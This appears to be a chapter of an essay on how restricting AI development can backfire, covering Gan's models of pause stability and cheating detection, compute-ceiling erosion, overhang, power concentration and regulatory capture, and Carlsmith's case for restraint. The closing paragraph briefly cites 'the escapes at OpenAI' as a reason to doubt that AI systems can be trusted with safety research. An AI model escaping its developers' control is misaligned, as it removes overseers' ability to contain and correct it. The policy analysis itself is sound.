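Even a justified restriction, with good triggers and a way to end it, can leave people less safe than before. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Joe Carlsmith gives one of the fullest accounts of how this happens. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes only for himself, argues for slowing AI when safety requires it. He worries most that doing so will concentrate power or give authoritarian states an advantage, and he thinks people who care about AI safety have often been too quick to dismiss the worry about authoritarian states.

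### Rivals overtake

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, estimates how long a leading country could pause before a rival overtook it. The scenario is the one from Gan's earlier work on when to pause, but the leader now has a rival six months behind, which does its own research and also picks up the leader's methods:

rival's monthly progress = its own research + 10.6% of the remaining gap

At first, 81% of the rival's progress comes from the leader's methods. Once the leader stops, the rival has less and less to copy, so it takes 12 months to catch up instead of six. If the leader spends those months on safety research, the chance of a catastrophe in either country falls from 80% to 29%. The lower figure assumes that the first country to finish also removes the danger from the other's AI. If the rival's AI stays dangerous until the rival finishes too, the risk is still 94%.

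Slowing down without stopping can make things worse. A monthly cap on risk lowers the leader's chance of causing a catastrophe from 75% to 65%, but with the rival racing, it raises the total risk from 80% to 97%. A rule that makes researchers use older models raises the total to 87%. Both rules slow the leader mainly near the end, when the models are most dangerous, and the rival then catches up with dangerous models of its own. Amodei's waiting period is of the same kind as the second rule, though it may be milder. Spreading the delay over the whole period works better. If the leader puts 5% of its computing power into research and 25% into safety throughout, the total risk falls to 41%.

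A country that wants to pause alone can gain time by guarding its secrets. If its methods reach the rival at half the rate, the longest possible pause grows from 12 months to about 15. Slowing the rival's own research by a quarter, as chip controls might, extends the pause from 12 months to 13.5.

If both countries pause, neither falls behind, but either could cheat. Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both comply and 1.0 if both race. A country that cheats successfully gets 3.2, and its victim gets 0.6. Inspectors detect cheating at an average rate of *m* times a month, which costs each country 27 × *m*. If a cheat needs *w* months to draw level, the chance of catching it in time is:

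1 − *e*^(−*mw*)

A country caught cheating ends up in a race and gets a payoff of 1.0. A 32% chance of being caught is enough to deter it, because the average payoff from cheating is then at most 2.5.

Both countries keep adding chips during the pause. The gap between their models stays the same, but with each month a rival that cheats could close it faster, so inspectors have to work harder to catch the cheating in time.

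| Months into the pause | Months a cheating rival needs to draw level | Detection rate needed per month | Each country's payoff after paying for inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The pause stops being stable after 18.9 months, when the payoff falls below the 1.0 that each country would get without an agreement. If inspections cost half as much, the pause lasts until month 31.8. If they cost twice as much, the countries never agree to it. If a country needs two months to restart after catching a cheat, the pause lasts only until month 10.9. For comparison, Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, would have the United States and China pause for five years.

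Gan chose illustrative values for the payoffs and the cost of inspections, so the exact dates mean little. An especially important assumption is that if only one country cheats, the risk of catastrophe rises from 10% to just 20%. If the risk rose above 34%, a country would do better by complying than by cheating, even if nobody could detect the cheating.

Carlsmith makes a similar point with an example in which the risk of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if both hold back. You should rush if the rival is rushing, but if the rival holds back, rushing adds 40 percentage points of risk. In that case, if holding back leads to a world halfway in value between one your country runs and one the rival runs, rushing is better only if you think the rival's world is worth less than about 11% of your own. *Let's think about slowing down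 AI* (Grace, 2022) likewise argues that if winning may kill everyone, the situation need not be an arms race. But a government that does not believe in the danger will still race, so convincing it may matter as much as inspecting it.

Fear of catastrophe can also weaken an agreement. When Gan uses the scenario's figure of 80% for the risk from a race, a country that caught its rival cheating would at first rather keep waiting than restart. Its threat to restart is therefore not credible until safety research has made a race less deadly, and the agreement is stable only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

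Governments should track how many chips the rival has and how quickly it could catch up. If they watch only whose models are better, they will miss the warning sign, because that gap doesn't change. The most direct remedy is to stop the chips from accumulating, since their growth shortens the time in Gan's model. Plan A would let the countries keep building but make the new computing power easy to destroy if the deal collapsed. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes two ways to do this: kill switches controlled by the rival, and data centres in third countries, where an attack is less likely to start a war. Military leaders may not accept either. An easier step would be to require both countries to do the same amount of safety research, which extends Gan's pause to month 25.5.

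### Compute ceilings erode

A compute ceiling loosens as methods improve, and Barnett gives a range of 3 to 60 times a year for how fast this happens. The low figure comes from models released between 2012 and 2023 and covers only the first stage of training. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) covers models from 2023 to 2025, includes later stages of training, and finds a rate of 16 to 60. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of about 10, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

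The table applies these rates for two years to the 10²⁴ ceiling in the Scher agreement.

| Yearly improvement | Improvement over two years | Compute needed today for the best model then allowed | Ceiling needed to keep capability constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 9 times | 9 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²³ |
| 10 times | 100 times | 10²⁶ | 10²² |
| 60 times | 3,600 times | 3.6 × 10²⁷ | 2.8 × 10²⁰ |

After two years at the low rate, the ceiling would allow a model roughly equivalent to one trained with twice the compute of DeepSeek-R1. At the high rate, it would allow a model far beyond the frontier of early 2026, when the largest training runs had probably passed 10²⁶ operations, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

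Regulators could lower the ceiling each year, but this may not be enough. If methods improve at the low rate, one of the 16-chip clusters that the agreement leaves unmonitored would need about 200 days to reach the lowered ceiling. At the high rate, it would need only about 12 hours, so inspectors would have to look for much smaller clusters. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also estimates that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing each year. Combined with even the low rate of improvement in methods, this would cut the cost of training a model of a given capability about 15-fold in two years.

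Methods might improve more slowly under a ceiling. Epoch AI thinks much of the recent gain came from better training data, including the outputs of larger models. One small model, DistilBERT, kept 97% of a larger model's abilities with 3% of its training compute. If nobody may train larger models, developers will have fewer new ones whose outputs they can use. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) also found that efficiency gains depend heavily on scale. For a run of 10¹⁶ operations, they may have been only 20-fold over a decade, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold. But a run of 10²⁴ operations is 100 million times larger than that, and the paper's experiments stopped at about 10¹⁸. AI that does research could also make methods improve faster.

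A ceiling has eroded when a permitted model can do something that only forbidden ones could do before. Regulators could test the best permitted models every few months and lower the ceiling as scores rise. This would probably work for a while at the low rate, but at the high rate they would also have to restrict research.

Carlsmith uses an estimate close to the low rate. By that estimate, if the leader pauses, a group with a tenth of its computing power could catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. He thinks that limits on computing could still hold for at least a few years, but that the surveillance needed to stop research everywhere would be much scarier than tracking chips.

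### Overhang

Critics of a pause worry that progress will jump when it ends. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that training compute for the largest models grows about fivefold a year. Suppose a halt lasts two years, while companies keep buying enough chips to sustain that growth and training methods become three times as efficient each year. The first large run afterwards could use 25 times the compute with methods nine times as efficient, equivalent to a 225-fold increase in compute. Safety researchers would have had no chance to study intermediate models, and the public would have had no chance to adapt to them.

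The jump might be smaller than this, because companies buy many of their chips to train new models and would have less reason to buy them during a long halt. But they would still need chips to run existing models, and could switch some of those chips to training when the halt ended.

It is also unclear whether fast progress after a pause is more dangerous than steady progress. In Gan's model of one laboratory, even a pause that teaches researchers nothing lowers total risk if it begins before month 12.8, because progress is faster afterward. A later pause raises the risk. These results assume that doubling the speed of progress at most doubles the danger in each month. If danger rises faster than speed, an overhang can do serious harm. Nobody has measured this relationship, and Grace thinks the argument that steadier progress is safer could go either way.

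Regulators can easily see the overhang by comparing the largest training run that existing chips could support with the largest the rules allow. They can then remove the limit in stages. Raising a compute ceiling threefold at a time would release a 25-fold increase in computing power in three steps, and regulators could test the new models after each. They cannot release better methods gradually, which is another reason to lower the ceiling as methods improve. Carlsmith also thinks restraint should continue at each new level of capability, rather than end in a return to the race after one pause.

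None of this helps if an agreement collapses suddenly, because governments would then have no reason to raise the limit slowly. Plan A's provision for destroying new data centres would remove much of the overhang in that case, but the countries would keep whatever methods they had discovered.

### Power concentrates

Carlsmith is less worried about ordinary domestic regulation. America's aviation regulator certifies planes without building any, and several companies still compete to make them. A government could likewise approve AI models without owning them.

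Restricting AI is harder between rival countries because they have no neutral regulator. If an American company had to prove to an international agency that its next model was safe, it might have to reveal its most valuable methods, and the US government would assume that Chinese staff would pass them on. Any secret project could then use those methods, which would shorten the time a pause could last. The countries could avoid this by sharing everything in one joint project, or one country could become powerful enough to enforce the rules on the rest. Either outcome would put a great deal of power in a few hands.

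In 2024 Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies use AI to gain military superiority and offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for their support. Carlsmith is particularly uneasy about using military dominance to enforce restraint, even when democracies do it.

Exemptions can also concentrate power. A limit on release leaves the developer, and any customers the government approves, with a model that nobody else can use. If that model is much better than other models at breaking into computers, everyone else has to trust those with access not to misuse it. The danger is greatest if the officials who grant exemptions also use the exempt models, or if they give no reasons and set no end date.

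Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among several independent bodies, requiring them to be open about their work, and using sunset clauses. Under Plan A, each country would regulate its own companies and other countries would verify what it was doing, so there would be no single global regulator. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that countries could declare. It also reports that the equipment for checking them would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre, which is cheap if the estimate is right. But the plan protects countries from one another better than it protects citizens from their own governments, so citizens would still need domestic courts and legislatures to protect them.

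Unrestricted AI could also concentrate power in a company or government that gets far ahead of everyone else. A pause might give countries time to prevent this, so Carlsmith leaves open whether restraint makes the problem better or worse overall.

### Leading firms protect themselves

Three days after Amodei's September essay, EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* suggested several ways the leading companies might benefit from a slowdown. It might prevent stricter laws, such as Senator Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence. Expensive safety standards and limits on chip exports might keep smaller competitors from catching up, especially Chinese ones such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. A slowdown would also give the companies time to earn back what they had spent on existing models, and a respectable excuse if progress was stalling anyway.

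The last suggestion is the weakest, because Astra had met OpenAI's Critical threshold less than two weeks before Amodei's essay, which does not look like stalling. The charge about stricter laws fits Altman and Brockman's proposal, which left the government out, better than Amodei's November plan, which would let the government block training.

The worry about smaller competitors is more serious, because even well-meant rules can favour large companies. If safety tests cost every developer $50 million a year, a company with revenue of $500 million would spend 10% of its revenue on them, while one with $50 billion would spend 0.1%. Amodei's rules would spare most small firms because they would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, but a newcomer would still face the full cost just as it began to compete with the leaders.

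A company can benefit from a rule that is also good for everyone else, so its motives do not show whether the rule is justified. A clearer warning sign is a company supporting the parts that burden its rivals while lobbying against the parts that would bind itself. Another is a fall in the number of companies near the frontier after the rule takes effect, though rising training costs could also cause this.

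EconoTimes argues that governments have leverage because AI needs scarce chips and huge data centres. They should use that leverage to set and enforce limits rather than rely on an agreement among the companies. They could also pay for some of the testing, so that the cost doesn't shut out small developers with safe models.

### A badly aimed limit discredits later ones

A government under pressure to act may restrict whatever is easiest to restrict. The restrictions then burden harmless users while the dangerous activity continues elsewhere. Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* lists possibilities that Bostrom warns about, including secret development, a larger military role and "regulatory theater", meaning rules that look protective but do little.

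Grace is less concerned about poorly targeted restrictions, because badly designed rules usually slow things down too. That is reasonable if the only goal is to slow AI as a whole, but slowing the wrong things can do harm. As an example of societies holding back valuable technologies, Grace cites strep A vaccines, which American regulators kept out of human trials from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. A vaccine might have prevented only some of those deaths, but the case also shows how long a harmful restriction can last.

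A restriction may do more damage by making later restrictions less likely than through its direct cost. Suppose a limit costs $500 million and prevents $1 billion of harm, and so looks worthwhile. Suppose it also annoys people enough to reduce the chance of a later limit, which would have saved $20 billion, by 5 percentage points. That is an expected loss of another $1 billion, so the first limit does more harm than good. The earlier calculations that favoured pausing on weak warnings leave out this loss, so regulators should be somewhat less willing to pause than those calculations imply, especially if each pause is long and visible.

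Carlsmith also worries about backlash and political polarization. Regulators can reduce both by stating in advance which harm a limit should prevent and how they will measure it. If users move to an equally capable model, as attackers could have done if GPT-5.5 matched Fable 5, regulators should change the limit or drop it. They should also admit false alarms, because a short pause that ends with a published test result is easier to forgive than one they keep defending after the reason for it has gone.

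### Why Carlsmith supports restraint anyway

Carlsmith acknowledges all these dangers but still wants governments to be able to stop AI development. He argues that in some realistic scenarios humanity survives only if it slows development down, and that opponents who admit this but reject any slowdown are in effect accepting that "our plan is to die".

He also thinks waiting could easily do more good than harm for at least a few years. For people alive today, his break-even point is close to the one worked out earlier from the world's death rate, a fall in AI risk of just under 1 percentage point a year. For humanity's long-term survival, a fall of about 0.1 points a year is enough, because he thinks the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from other causes, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, is about the same size. Researchers would probably make the most progress in the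 early years, since the easiest safety research should come first.

That calculation assumes a restriction with no side effects. If a real one added half a percentage point a year to the risk of permanent dictatorship, and dictatorship were as bad as extinction, AI risk would have to fall by an extra half a point a year to justify the restriction. Carlsmith accepts that such harms could eventually outweigh the benefits of restraint, even while AI remained dangerous. He therefore objects to campaigners who would keep a halt in place until researchers had near-proof of safety, however slowly the risk was falling.

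Carlsmith answers the claim that a worldwide agreement is impossible by arguing that political will could change quickly as AI transforms people's lives. In the Second World War, the Allies mobilized 60 to 80 million people and spent about $6 trillion in today's money. But they were fighting a visible enemy, and voters may find it harder to make sacrifices over a danger that experts still dispute.

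He disagrees with supporters of a ban who want to give up on making AI safe with current methods. Some of them would use the time to make human researchers more intelligent, but he expects that to take more than a decade, probably longer than a ban would last. He would rather use AI for much of the safety research during a shorter period of restraint. This plan requires AI systems that people can trust with that research, and the escapes at OpenAI put that trust in doubt. If AI cannot do the work safely, a few years of restraint will achieve much less, and supporters of restraint will have to defend a longer halt and the heavier policing it would need.
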